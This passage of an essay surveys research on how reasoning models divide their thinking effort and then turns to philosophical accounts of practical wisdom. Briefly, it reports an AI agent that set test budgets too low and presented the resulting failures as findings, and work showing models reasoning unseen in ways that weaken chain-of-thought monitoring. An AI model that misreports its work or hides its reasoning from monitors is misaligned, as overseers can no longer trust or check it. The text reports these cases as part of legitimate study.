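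The average efficiency was 0.10 with advisory allowances and −0.60 with binding ones. If random order would solve 8 problems and the best plan 18, an efficiency of 0.10 means solving 9 and −0.60 means solving only 2. The second figure somewhat understates the models' performance, because the random orders were scored under the advisory rule in both cases, without binding allowances.

A better comparison keeps the model's choice of problems, their order and the total budget, and changes only the allowances. Giving each chosen problem an equal share closed 57% of the gap between the binding and advisory scores, so the models would have done better with equal shares than with their own estimates of how much each problem needed. Giving each problem the amount it actually needed plus 20% closed 89% of the gap.

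Attempting problems they couldn't solve was only part of the models' trouble. Ten configurations made new plans for groups containing only problems they had already solved. With binding allowances, 66 of the 71 valid plans still scored below zero. Some error is unavoidable, since a model may use 3,000 tokens on a problem one day and 4,000 the next, but a planner that accounted for this variation would leave a margin.

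Extended reasoning generally made the models better at solving problems, but not consistently better at planning. It did help them recognise questions with no possible answer. The ten models tested both ways left out an average of 47% of these questions with extended reasoning and 26% without it. Earlier studies of abstention, however, had found that training models to reason made them less likely to abstain.

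*TRIAGE* cannot test whether models favour more valuable problems, because every problem is worth one point. Points that varied with difficulty would have revealed which problems were hard. Models also have to plan in advance, so they cannot notice while working that a problem is harder than it looked. They could do so in the exams set by Fan and colleagues, but most still worked through the problems in order.

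### When people give up and models continue

Neither study shows how long a model persists with one problem it is failing to solve. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared models with people on this, using existing data from three kinds of reasoning task. The models were DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, GLM-4.5-Air and two sizes of gpt-oss, plus DeepSeek-V3, which does not write a separate reasoning trace, for comparison.

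The main comparison used 400 visual puzzles and 4,091 attempts by people, who edited a grid to build their answers. On the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones. Models' successful traces were about 21% shorter than their failed ones. When Wang analysed both groups together, the difference between them was −0.66 on a logarithmic scale, which means the ratio of successful to failed length was about half as large for models as for people.

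Some people seem to have given up early. In the quickest quarter of failed attempts, the typical person edited the grid 16 times, compared with 79 times in the slowest quarter. The models' failed traces contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "actually", than successful traces of the same length.

On a test of intuitive reasoning about physical and social situations, the difference was in the same direction but smaller (−0.41). The human half of the pattern was weak on this test and could have been due to chance.

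The results for relational reasoning were different. When Wang analysed people and models separately, successful attempts were longer than failed ones in both groups. When Wang analysed the two groups together on the 58 problems they shared, people's successful attempts were still longer, but models' failed attempts were again longer than their successful ones. The joint analysis assumes that each problem lengthens human and model attempts by the same proportion, and people largely determined that proportion because they made far more attempts. Each model also made only five to eight errors on this task. Because the errors were so few and the result for models reverses with the method, the relational data provide little evidence about whether models persist for too long.

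Even the visual puzzle results could have another explanation. The data contained only one attempt by each model at each puzzle, so Wang compared models that solved a puzzle with models that failed it, rather than one model's successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle. The human records did not identify the participants either. Careful people may take longer and succeed more often, which could produce the human results without anyone having judged that it was time to give up.

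Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't prove that the models were wrong to continue. Some worthwhile searches will fail after a long time even under the best stopping rule. A model that stopped whenever success looked doubtful would produce fewer long failures, but it might also give up on some problems it would have solved. Wang suggests that models could persist too long because they overestimate what another step will achieve, or because their training rewarded features of long answers that don't improve accuracy.

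An experiment could distinguish useful persistence from waste. Wang proposes giving the same model the same puzzle many times, with a randomly chosen token limit each time, and measuring

P(correct | limit set to *b*, model, puzzle)

If this probability keeps rising with *b*, the long attempts are worthwhile on average, even though many of them fail. If it levels off while the traces keep growing, the extra tokens add nothing. The test that cut DeepSeek-R1 off early had a similar design, but it used easy maths problems with little left to gain.

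### What the length of a trace measures

Wang's data came from a study by De Varda and colleagues (2025) whose title, *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, suggests a closer resemblance between models and people. The study tested seven kinds of task, including arithmetic, logic and visual puzzles, and found that problems that took people longer also produced longer traces. The correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.89, according to *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025).

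Their result is compatible with Wang's. Suppose people spend 20 seconds on an easy puzzle, and on a hard one they spend 80 seconds when they succeed and 40 when they fail. A model writes 1,000 tokens on the easy puzzle, and on the hard one it writes 3,000 when it succeeds and 9,000 when it fails. Both take longer on the hard puzzle, so their times match across puzzles. But on the hard puzzle, people spend less time when they fail than when they succeed, while the model spends more.

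Wang summarises several published replies from critics. Marin Dujmović argued that a correlation in behaviour doesn't show that people and models reason by similar mechanisms. Ivan Vankov and colleagues found that raising the reasoning effort made little difference to accuracy on five of the six tasks they examined, so models may produce more tokens on harder problems without those tokens helping much. Y. Hu suggested that the tokens may be a performance that training rewards, rather than a record of how much thought a problem needs. De Varda and colleagues answered that the correlation is real and needs explaining, and that a trace can reflect the effort a problem takes without faithfully describing the reasoning.

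The regularity has held in at least one further test. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared human response times with the lengths of models' reasoning traces on problems that require choosing the best explanation. Longer questions take longer to read, and question length alone correlated with human response time at 0.67, so the researchers removed its effect. Trace length still tracked human response time for models such as GPT-OSS-120B.

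*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that changing the reasoning budget of two GPT-OSS models did not affect how closely their traces matched human effort. It also warns that token count is a rough measure of computation, because the amount of useful processing per token can vary.

There is good evidence that reasoning models write longer traces for harder problems, but much weaker evidence that they choose the length by weighing what more thought would achieve. Only the second claim matters for allocation, because a model could write more about every hard problem and still waste most of its thinking on hard problems that are worth little or that it cannot solve.

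Trace length may also be becoming a worse measure as models improve. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The Chinese news service 凤凰网科技 describes one of the tests behind this conclusion in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes.

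OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to how well a model predicts text before it is trained to reason, and to some changes in its internal design. Companies are likely to keep improving text prediction and making such design changes as they build stronger models.

Tokens are still a sound measure of the resources that thinking uses, whether or not they contribute to the answer, but they are a poorer measure of how much thinking took place. This especially affects the exam study, in which Fan and colleagues counted a question as neglected when the model wrote nothing about it. That is reasonable for a model that needs to write to solve the question. But GPT-6 Astra might answer the same question correctly without any reasoning tokens, and writing nothing about it would then be the best use of the token budget.

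Written reasoning was not always the best use of tokens for older models either. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) compared one long attempt with several short ones on formal proofs, where a program could pick out any attempt that worked. The model solved 34.8% of the problems with written reasoning and one attempt at each, using about 744,000 tokens in total. It solved 36.4% with several attempts and no separate reasoning, using about 190,000. The advantage depends on a program to check the answers, which the engineer doesn't have for her pension.

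### Newer models and longer work

The models in the exam study and in Wang's comparison are now well behind the best, and the available evidence on how newer models divide their effort is less direct. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) measured the share of spending on generated tokens that went on reasoning rather than on the final answer. For GPT-5.5 on graduate-level science questions, the share rose from 76.7% at the "high" effort setting to 85.5% at the next setting up. Across the paper's tests, higher effort often improved accuracy only slightly. The user chooses the effort setting, so they are partly responsible for how well the tokens are used, though they may not know how hard the question is.

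Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on work that its own staff do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. One possible cause is that the models stopped too soon, though the result doesn't show how they divided their effort. A mediocre research plan can look finished, without the clear signs of error that a wrong answer to a puzzle often gives. An agent that sees nothing wrong with its first draft will expect little benefit from revising it.

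But spending a lot does not guarantee good research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Poor allocation could have caused this, but so could a lack of good ideas.

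One of Epoch's tasks did require a model to set a thinking budget. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to test other models. It allowed them so few tokens that 22% of the runs ended without an answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about what the other models could do. This is a single case, but misreading the failures was a more serious mistake than setting the budget too low. A first budget is easy to misjudge, and the unanswered runs were the evidence that would have let GPT-6 Astra correct it.

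## Can a model be trained to think only as long as it pays?

Developers can train a model to reach answers with fewer tokens, often with no measurable loss of accuracy on questions with known answers. It is harder to show that the model has learned which questions are worth more thought. Most methods also penalise every token equally and treat every correct answer as equally valuable.

### Rewarding the gain and charging for the length

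De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, based their training on the value of computation. They score a reasoning trace as follows:

reward = log P(right answer | question, trace) − log P(right answer | question) − γ × length

The first two terms measure how much the trace raises the probability the model assigns to the right answer. Length is the number of tokens in the trace, and γ is the penalty per token. Both probabilities come from the model being trained, so the researchers don't need a second model to evaluate its reasoning.

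Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.25 to the right answer to a science question before it reasons, and γ is 0.01. The model then writes four traces.

| Trace | Tokens | Probability of right answer | Gain | Charge | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.80 | 1.16 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| B | 100 | 0.95 | 1.34 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| C | 150 | 0.99 | 1.38 | 1.50 | −0.12 |
| D | 60 | 0.20 | −0.22 | 0.60 | −0.82 |

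The average reward is 0.04. Training keeps the traces that score above the average, A and B, and discards the others. Trace C leads to the surest answer, but compared with B it gains only 0.04 before a 0.50 penalty for its 50 extra tokens.

The researchers fine-tune the original model on the traces they kept, which makes it more likely to write similar ones. The new model then writes four traces for each question, and the process repeats for five rounds. When answers can be checked, the researchers can also discard traces that end in a wrong answer. After training, the model can't calculate rewards because it no longer has the right answer to compare with. Instead, it follows a habit, like the stopping rule that Callaway and colleagues' agent learned through practice.

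The choice of γ matters a great deal. De Sabbata and colleagues used 0.1. In the example, that value would lower the average reward to −7.84. Training would then keep A, and would also keep D unless the check on final answers caught it, even though D made the right answer less likely. The example exaggerates the danger, since the gains can be much larger when the right answer is a long string that the model would hardly ever write unprompted. The researchers report that small changes in γ made little difference.

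The reward differs from the value of computation in several ways. It scores a finished trace, whereas in the theory an agent decides before each step whether that step is worth taking. The agent should also stop when no further computation is worthwhile, but this training keeps the best of four traces even if all four have negative rewards and the model should have answered immediately. Finally, the reward counts gains in log-probability even when they don't improve the decision. Raising the probability of the right answer from 1% to 10% adds as much to the reward as raising it from 10% to 100%, though the first change will rarely alter the model's answer.

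De Sabbata and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 4,096 questions about school science, common sense, arithmetic and logical deduction. They compared the results with those of STaR, an earlier method that also trains a model on its own successful traces but doesn't penalise length. A question counted as easy if the original model answered it correctly without reasoning.

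| Model and training | Adjusted accuracy | Average tokens | Tokens, hard questions | Tokens, easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, STaR | 47.4% | 223 | 195 | 128 |
| 3B, with charge for length | 50.1% | 171 | 145 | 72 |
| 8B, STaR | 61.9% | 215 | 202 | 130 |
| 8B, with charge for length | 63.5% | 146 | 139 | 89 |

The penalty reduced tokens by 23% on the smaller model and 32% on the larger. Accuracy was the same or higher, though the differences were within the margins of error. The smaller model also became more selective, using 44% fewer tokens on easy questions and 26% fewer on hard ones. The larger model cut both by about 31%, so there is no sign that it got better at matching the length of its reasoning to what each question needed.

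### Controlling effort on one problem

Another approach lets the user decide how long the model should think. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They rewarded the model for answering correctly and for keeping to a length stated in the prompt. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model was more accurate than the much larger GPT-4o when both reasoned at the same length.

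A developer soon applied the technique to its own model. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes about 300 training steps that rewarded the model for matching a requested length, chosen from five between 1,024 and 16,384 tokens. About 100 further steps treated the length as a maximum, so that the model would use fewer tokens where it could. Only this last stage gives the model a reason to judge how much thought a problem needs. Otherwise the user has to know that in advance, and the engineer misjudged it for her pension.

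A developer can also leave the model unchanged and interrupt it. The simplest way is budget forcing, which *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) describes. The software stops the reasoning at a token limit and makes the model answer. This controls token use but ignores whether the model is ready to answer.

Other methods look for a sign that the model has thought enough. *NEAT* (2026) describes two. Dynasor asks the model for a trial answer at regular intervals and stops the thinking when several answers in a row agree. DEER asks for a trial answer when the model produces a word such as "wait", which often marks a change of direction, and stops the thinking if the model is confident in that answer.

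Both signs are unreliable. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) applied them to complete traces from five models on five benchmarks. When confidence first passed 95%, the trial answer was wrong 44% of the time. When three consecutive trial answers first agreed, they were wrong 64% of the time, and up to 83% on competition mathematics. The models would probably have got some of these questions wrong however long they continued, so the figures overstate the harm from stopping. But they show that a model can settle on an answer long before it has good grounds for it. Three matching answers mean only that the latest steps didn't change the answer, and a myopic policy stops too early for a similar reason.

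*SanSi* (2026) found the same weakness in a different kind of model, which passes a question through the same layers repeatedly instead of writing out its reasoning. The model's confidence kept rising after its answer had settled, whether the answer was right or wrong. Stopping at a set level of confidence, or once the answer was stable, never beat giving every question the same number of passes.

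Researchers have had more success with signals inside the model. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes, small programs trained to predict a model's answer from its internal activity. The probes' confidence closely matched how often the model would be right if forced to answer, both on a broad test of knowledge and on harder science questions. In one case, the probe predicted the model's answer with high confidence from the first step, although the model wrote in its trace that it needed to recall a term. Cutting such text saves money without changing the answer. In another case, the probe's prediction shifted just as the model worked out something about some computer code in its trace, so cutting the trace before that point would have changed the answer.

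Even a good signal needs a threshold. Some methods set it using practice questions, so that the error rate should stay below a limit the user chooses. According to *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026), several prominent methods, including DEER, offer no such control. Such a limit at least lets the engineer take stakes into account. They could accept one error in ten on questions about printers, but only one in a thousand on questions about pensions.

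### Dividing effort between problems

A model that manages its effort well on single problems may still be poor at dividing a budget among several. Fan and colleagues found that reasoning models given a whole exam mostly answered the questions in the order they appeared. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ROI-Reasoning*, trained a model to divide a budget. It sees three mathematics problems and must take them in the order given, with one token limit for all three. For each problem, it either skips it or first predicts whether the solution will take fewer than 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more than 512.

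In training, the model first learns from examples, with "skip" as the correct response to problems it has repeatedly failed. It then practises on whole papers through reinforcement learning, earning a point for each problem only if its answer is right and its forecast was accurate. Zhao and colleagues used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model without special training in long reasoning. The table shows average scores out of 3 on papers that put harder problems first.

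| Token limit | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| 1,024 | 0.49 | 1.12 |
| 4,096 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

With 512 tokens, the trained model also beat DeepSeek-V3.2, which has more than 400 times as many parameters and scored 0.49.

The last row helps to separate better problem-solving from better rationing of tokens. The original model scored no better with 4,096 tokens than with 2,048, so by then the limit no longer restricted it. The trained model still scored about half a point higher, and that lead must come mostly from solving problems better. Two other results are evidence that it also rations its tokens better. When the limit dropped from 4,096 to 512, the original model lost about three-quarters of its score, while the trained model lost less than a fifth. The trained model also saved more of its tokens for the later problems.

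The forecasts were right 87% to 92% of the time, but this accuracy may not come entirely from self-knowledge. The model is rewarded when the forecast and the length agree, so it may partly be writing to fit the forecast. A version trained in two similar stages without forecasts, and rewarded only for right answers, did slightly better at 1,024 tokens (1.19), the limit used in training, but scored only 0.68 at 512 tokens. Forecasting therefore seems to help mainly when the budget is tighter than any used in training.

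Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, left the model alone and trained a small separate program to divide the budget. Here the budget is the number of complete answers the model writes to a question, which can be 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16, and the most common answer wins. The aim is the highest average accuracy for a given average number of answers. For each question, the ideal choice is the number *b* that maximises

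accuracy with *b* answers − λ × *b*

where λ is the price of one answer. If the total comes out over budget, the researchers raise λ, and if it comes out under, they lower it. They prove that a higher price never leads to more spending, so this search finds the right price quickly.

This is one way to set λ, the penalty for thinking longer. Someone still has to set the budget, but nobody has to guess λ, because it follows from the size of the budget and how much the other questions could gain from a share of it.

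To find the ideal choice, Zhai and colleagues needed to know how accurate the model would be with each number of answers, so they collected 48 answers to every question. The small program then learned to predict the ideal choice from clues that were quick to obtain, such as the question's length and how uncertain the model was on a single attempt. Under the ideal division, easy and hopeless questions got one answer each, and most of the budget went to questions of medium difficulty.

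They tested this on 200 competition-style and 200 grade-school mathematics problems. With an average budget of three answers per question, the program raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on the harder set from 51.7% to 57.5%, close to the ideal 58.6%. This comparison overstates the benefit, because the baseline that gave every question the same budget could not be set to three answers and used two. A vote between two answers is no better than a single answer, since the two can only agree or tie. Random budgets averaging almost exactly three answers scored 53.4%, so choosing budgets well added about four percentage points.

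These experiments count every question equally, but the formula could account for stakes if someone told the program how much each question matters. Suppose λ is 0.02 and writing eight answers instead of one raises accuracy from 70% to 80%. The gain of 0.10 is less than the extra penalty of 7 × 0.02 = 0.14, so one answer is enough for the engineer's printer. If being right about the pension matters ten times as much, the gain is 1.0 and the model should write all eight.

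### The effort settings on commercial models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google let customers choose roughly how hard a model works, and the model then decides how much work to put into each request. Anthropic's *Effort* lists five levels, from low to max. Most Claude models default to high, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 default to medium. The setting is "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and it also affects how often the model uses tools. Within a level, according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude assesses how complex each request is and may answer a simple one without thinking. A customer who wants a firm limit must set a separate token cap.

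OpenAI offers up to seven reasoning settings, from none to max, depending on the model. Its models also use fewer tokens on simpler tasks at the same setting. Some models have a "pro" mode that does more work on difficult tasks, and OpenAI charges for the extra tokens. If a customer sets the token cap too low, the model can run out of tokens while reasoning, and the customer pays without getting an answer. OpenAI suggests leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens at first.

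Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement, with levels such as low, medium and high, plus an independent hard cut-off. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* calls the levels relative guidelines.

The developers' advice suggests that extra thought often isn't worthwhile. Anthropic says in its guide that Claude Fable 5.2 reaches most of its capability at the "high" setting, and that "max" often adds only a little. OpenAI recommends its second-highest setting only where a customer's own tests show a clear benefit. So the customer has to find the right level by trial, which the engineer can't do because she has only one pension.

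In these documents, the model adjusts to a request's complexity, and the customer accounts for its stakes. OpenAI, for example, recommends high effort for "high-value tasks". But complexity and stakes often don't match. "Shall I sign this?" is a simple request, but a lot can depend on the answer. If the engineer had chosen low effort for the printers and forgotten to change it, the model would have used low effort on the pension too. Anthropic lets users of its app change the level mid-conversation, though higher levels use up their allowance faster. Its developer guide warns that on long agent tasks at low effort, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check.

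### What a price per token leaves out

Token counts measure computation, which is only loosely related to what the user loses by waiting. Sixteen answers generated in parallel use sixteen times as many tokens as one but may take hardly any longer, whereas the user has to wait for the whole of a single trace sixteen times as long. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts do not directly capture delay, tool use or the resources needed to check an answer. De Sabbata and colleagues say that an agent working online would also need a penalty for using tools.

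All three training schemes also leave out how much harm an error does. A wrong answer earns no reward, whether it would have spoiled a quiz or lost someone her savings. A developer could weight the rewards, as in the example of the ten, but a model trained this way would also have to recognise from a request how much the user stood to lose.

There is some evidence that models trained to reason more briefly can reason worse on tasks outside their training. De Sabbata and colleagues tested their models on a broad multiple-choice test on which they had not trained. The penalty for length again reduced token use, by 36% on the smaller model and 28% on the larger. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 27.0% to 29.5%, but the larger model's fell from 40.2% to 36.4%. Both models also scored two to three points lower than STaR on logical deduction, which takes the longest reasoning traces. The margins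 of error overlap in each case, so the losses may be due to chance, but they are too large to assume that shorter reasoning leaves accuracy unchanged.

All of this evidence comes from questions whose answers a program can check. The reward used by De Sabbata and colleagues requires a right answer whose probability can be measured. Their method does not strictly require checkable questions, but they trained only on those. Zhao and colleagues extended their own method to multiple-choice questions and computer code, which is longer and more varied than a number but can still be tested. On the hardest papers with the tightest limit, it scored 0.73, against 0.18 for a method that used a separate model to plan the budget. Zhai and colleagues relied on voting, which requires answers short enough to match exactly, so it would not work for sixteen letters of advice about a pension, which will never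 be identical.

A developer could use an expert's advice as the right answer, but this would reward whatever reasoning made the model most likely to repeat the expert, even where a good adviser would have asked the engineer what she wanted. The developer could instead wait to see how each pension turned out, but that would take decades and would reward some reckless choices that happened to succeed.

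The Monitor-Generate-Verify design would rely less on an answer key. Oh and Gobet derived it from psychologists' theories of metacognition but have not tested it. The system would choose a strategy based on information about itself and the task. It would then check whether the result is coherent, plausible and closer to the goal, and use the outcome to choose better next time. An agent could apply these checks to a question about a pension. But Oh and Gobet do not claim that the design uses effort in the best way. They also point out that John Flavell's theory, one of those they drew on, includes no working memory to carry information from one attempt to the next, so a system built on it alone could not detect that it had failed several times and ought to give up.

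## Can an agent think efficiently and still be unwise?

An agent can make the best use of its time and memory and still be unwise, because it may be pursuing the wrong ends. A bounded-optimal program with a swindler's utility function, for example, would be excellent at swindling people. Philosophers in Aristotle's tradition also object that even good ends are vague until someone works out what they mean in a particular case, and that no rule written in advance can settle that meaning.

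### Cleverness and wisdom

The swindler has what Aristotle, in *Book 6* of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, calls cleverness, the ability to achieve whatever goal a person has set. Cleverness deserves praise if the goal is noble, and is mere ruthlessness if the goal is bad. Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and a true view of what is best. Aristotle thinks only good people have this view, because wickedness "causes us to be deceived about the starting-points of action". He also distinguishes deliberating well towards a particular goal from deliberating well towards the goal of life as a whole, and the swindler does only the first.

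A defender of the formal account can accept all this. She can say that bounded optimality describes cleverness, which is one component of practical wisdom, and that the agent's ends come from somewhere else. Aristotle seems to make a similar division when he writes that virtue makes us aim at the right target and practical wisdom makes us do what leads to it. The swindler is then no objection to the theory, because his fault lies in his choice of ends, which the theory isn't meant to cover.

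This reply deals with the swindler, but it gives up the claim to have formalised all of practical wisdom. It also assumes that an agent can be given finished ends and then reason about how to reach them. Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, argues that Aristotle thought otherwise, and that finding and specifying the end is partly an intellectual problem that belongs to practical wisdom. Kristjánsson and colleagues agree. On their account, people first pick up good desires from those around them, without examining them. To be fully virtuous, they must later choose virtue for its own sake, and practical wisdom reshapes their desires as they do so.

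Hacker-Wright (2023), in *Practical Wisdom, Extended Rationality, and Human Agency*, makes the point with an example from Sergio Tenenbaum, in which a man swims through shark-infested water to retrieve a five-dollar bill. Most people who did this would be acting against their own preferences. But suppose this man has a 1% chance of dying, values the bill at 1 and values his life at only 50. Swimming then maximises his expected utility, since it is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.49 and staying ashore is worth 0. Hacker-Wright says the man is still irrational, because anyone who reasons correctly about the two ends can see that a life is worth more than five dollars.

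Two people might stay on the shore for different reasons. One happens to prefer safety to five dollars, while the other understands why her life matters more. Hacker-Wright holds that they are using different abilities, although they behave alike. Both get the same score under bounded optimality. But if the first person came to prefer the five dollars, she would start swimming and could not discover her mistake through her own reasoning.

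Much the same applies to an agent that never questions the utility function its designer wrote. Stichter (2023) observes that people inherit their first idea of a good life and may follow it reliably even when it is mistaken and harms them. Stichter concludes that practical wisdom has to include critical reflection on that idea.

### What would help this friend?

Even someone whose ends are beyond criticism still has to think about them. In *Phronesis and the Virtues*, the philosopher Daniel Russell (2014) finds three parts in Aristotle's account of a decision. A person starts with an indeterminate end, such as being a good friend, works out what that end amounts to in the case at hand, and then looks for effective means to it.

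Working out what an end consists of is different from finding a means to it. Wiggins gives a cloak as an example of a means, because it keeps a cold person warm and we can say what being warm is without mentioning cloaks. But some actions are part of the end they serve. Listening to a friend in trouble is part of being a good friend at that moment, rather than a way to produce friendship as a separate result.

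Calculating expected utility requires a number for every outcome, and an indeterminate end doesn't provide one. Suppose the engineer wants a secure old age and scores each outcome 1 if she is secure and 0 if she is not. As before, the pension pays 12 thousand pounds a year, and the exchange pays 14 thousand with probability 0.6 or 8 thousand otherwise. If "secure" means always having at least 10 thousand, keeping the pension scores 1 and the exchange scores 0.6. If it means being able to afford care that costs 13 thousand, keeping the pension scores 0 and the exchange still scores 0.6. The best choice reverses even though the probabilities and the end as she would state it are the same.

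The formal theorist's best reply is that an agent can be uncertain about values as well as facts. Thinking about ends then has a value, like any other computation. The robot in the off-switch game reasons this way when it waits for a human to reveal what she wants.

Suppose the engineer's friend has lost his job. She could give him £1,000 or spend several Saturdays helping him apply for jobs. She knows how he would react to each, but is unsure which would really help him. She assigns a probability of 0.7 to the view that helping means relieving his money worries, and 0.3 to the view that it means protecting his independence. The money is worth 10 on the first view and −5 on the second, and the Saturdays are worth 4 on both.

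If she decides now, the money is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5 and the Saturdays are worth 4, so she should give him the money. If an hour's reflection would settle which view is right, she can expect 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. The hour is therefore worth 2.7, less the value of whatever else she could have done with it. By the same reasoning, she can stop reflecting once more reflection would not change what she does for him, even if she has no complete theory of friendship.

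This is a good answer to the complaint that ends are indeterminate, because it makes specifying them part of the theory. But it relies on judgments it doesn't explain, including how to compare the two views. Nothing in either view determines how its units compare with the other's. If independence matters five times as much as those numbers imply, the money is worth −25 on the second view and the Saturdays 20. Overall, the money is then worth −0.5 and the Saturdays 8.8, so she should choose the Saturdays. The engineer has to judge how much a friend's independence matters compared with his peace of mind, which is close to the question she was trying to answer.

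She also had to think of both views herself. In a story Hacker-Wright retells from Augustine's *Confessions*, an alternative appears by chance. At 31, Augustine was anxiously preparing a speech full of lies in praise of the emperor when he passed a cheerful drunken beggar in Milan. He thought that the beggar was happier than he was, and had come by his wine more honestly. Hacker-Wright uses the story to show that thinking about one's life as a whole is an ordinary activity that requires no philosophy. The story also suggests that a person may leave another way of living out of his calculation until something brings it to his attention.

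The reply also offers some help with the clever bad person, but only if he has some doubt about his values. Suppose a swindler values a fraud at 10 but thinks there is a 1% chance that it is really worth −50. Going ahead is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 50 = 9.4. Reflection that settled the question would let him avoid the possible loss and raise this to 9.9, so reflection is worth 0.5. If he is certain that the fraud is fine, reflection is worth nothing. His own calculation therefore gives him less reason to examine his starting-points as wickedness distorts them further.

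It is also unclear what reflection on ends would have to discover to settle the question. The engineer will eventually learn whether the shares went up, but she won't learn in the same way whether she was right about what friendship required. Swartwood (2022), in *Philosophical Foundations for the Study of Wisdom*, explains that facts alone never establish what someone ought to do. For example, "Recycling saves resources for future generations" supports "you ought to recycle" only if you also ought to save those resources. So an agent that computes more facts still needs a premise about what matters.

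Tiberius, in *Constructivism and Wise Judgment*, treats correct judgments about what we have most reason to do as the results of a process we can follow. If that is right, an agent that reflects on its ends is approximating the result of that process, and more computation could bring it closer. But the process is wise judgment, and Tiberius says a full defence of this view would need a comprehensive account of wisdom, which nobody has yet. A theorist who used this idea to formalise practical wisdom would be assuming part of what she set out to explain.

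### What no rule captures

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, doubts that anyone could write down what a wise person knows about how to live. He describes virtue as a sensitivity to what situations require. A kind person usually takes care not to upset people, but she also has to recognise when the important fact is that somebody else has a right. McDowell thinks that however subtle a set of rules is, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases, even to the person who wrote it. The writer need not have changed her mind, because the rules never fully expressed what she thought.

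McDowell's example is someone who misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend in trouble. Her concern for her friends, together with the fact that this one needs comfort, explains what she did. But suppose she had also promised the host that she would come. If she always ranked friendship above promises, she would choose wrongly on an evening when the trouble was small and the promise important. McDowell argues that nobody can rank concerns in advance for every situation. Instead, the wise person sees one fact as salient and acts on the concern it engages.

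McDowell argues that judgment can be rational without following a rule. Many philosophers have suspected that such judgment must be arbitrary, since a rational person treats like cases alike. McDowell answers with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil learns to add 2 and correctly writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008, convinced that he is doing the same thing as before. Everything he wrote up to 1,000 was consistent with both ways of continuing. According to McDowell, the rest of us continue in the same way as each other because we share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing. If even arithmetic depends on that sense, depending on it openly does not make moral judgment less rational.

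McDowell also considers how people learn. A child sees a few examples of kindness, hears some talk about why they were kind, and then acts kindly in new situations. Supposing that she worked out a hidden formula would make this harder to explain, because she would have had to guess the right formula from very little evidence.

The formal theorist can reply that a function can exist even if nobody can state it. If there is something the wise person would do in each situation, there is a function from situations to actions, however long it would take to write out. Computers already learn functions of this kind. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that its developers adjusted by training it on examples, and nobody can restate those numbers as a list of principles. This is fairly close to McDowell's own description of the child.

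The reply shows that uncodifiability doesn't rule out a mathematical theory. McDowell also doesn't prove uncodifiability. His argument from Wittgenstein removes one reason to expect a code, but it doesn't show that no code exists. His main support for that claim is how implausible a complete moral code seems.

But it is too easy to show that a function exists. A function that gives 1 to whatever the wise person would do and 0 to everything else scores every situation correctly. It fails the test of guidance, because an agent could maximise it only by already knowing what the wise person would do.

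Learning from examples gives more guidance, but it raises the same problem as the pupil who wrote 1,004. A thousand wise decisions are consistent with many different functions, so a system trained on them may depart from all of its teachers on the next case. Testing the system on further cases can justify more confidence, but developers still need people who can see what each case requires to mark the tests.

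There may also be situations in which no single utility function is right. McDowell says in a note that he doesn't assume there is always one right answer about what to do. If two actions are neither equally good nor one better than the other, any utility function will misdescribe them, because it has to give them equal or unequal numbers. A theorist could use several functions at once, but would then have to explain how the agent should choose when they disagree.

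### The four functions

The formal account is clearest on when to stop and when to defer, but neither is among the four functions that Kristjánsson and colleagues list. It handles those four less well.

The formal account captures part of the constitutive function, which is seeing what matters in a situation. Value-guided construal picks out the details worth including in a plan, but only from a list that someone else has drawn up. The account also separates beliefs from utilities, which conflicts with McDowell's view of perception. He holds that a physician who sees her colleague's slurred speech as a danger to patients is already seeing a reason to act, and he denies that we can split this perception into a neutral fact and a desire to which the fact is relevant.

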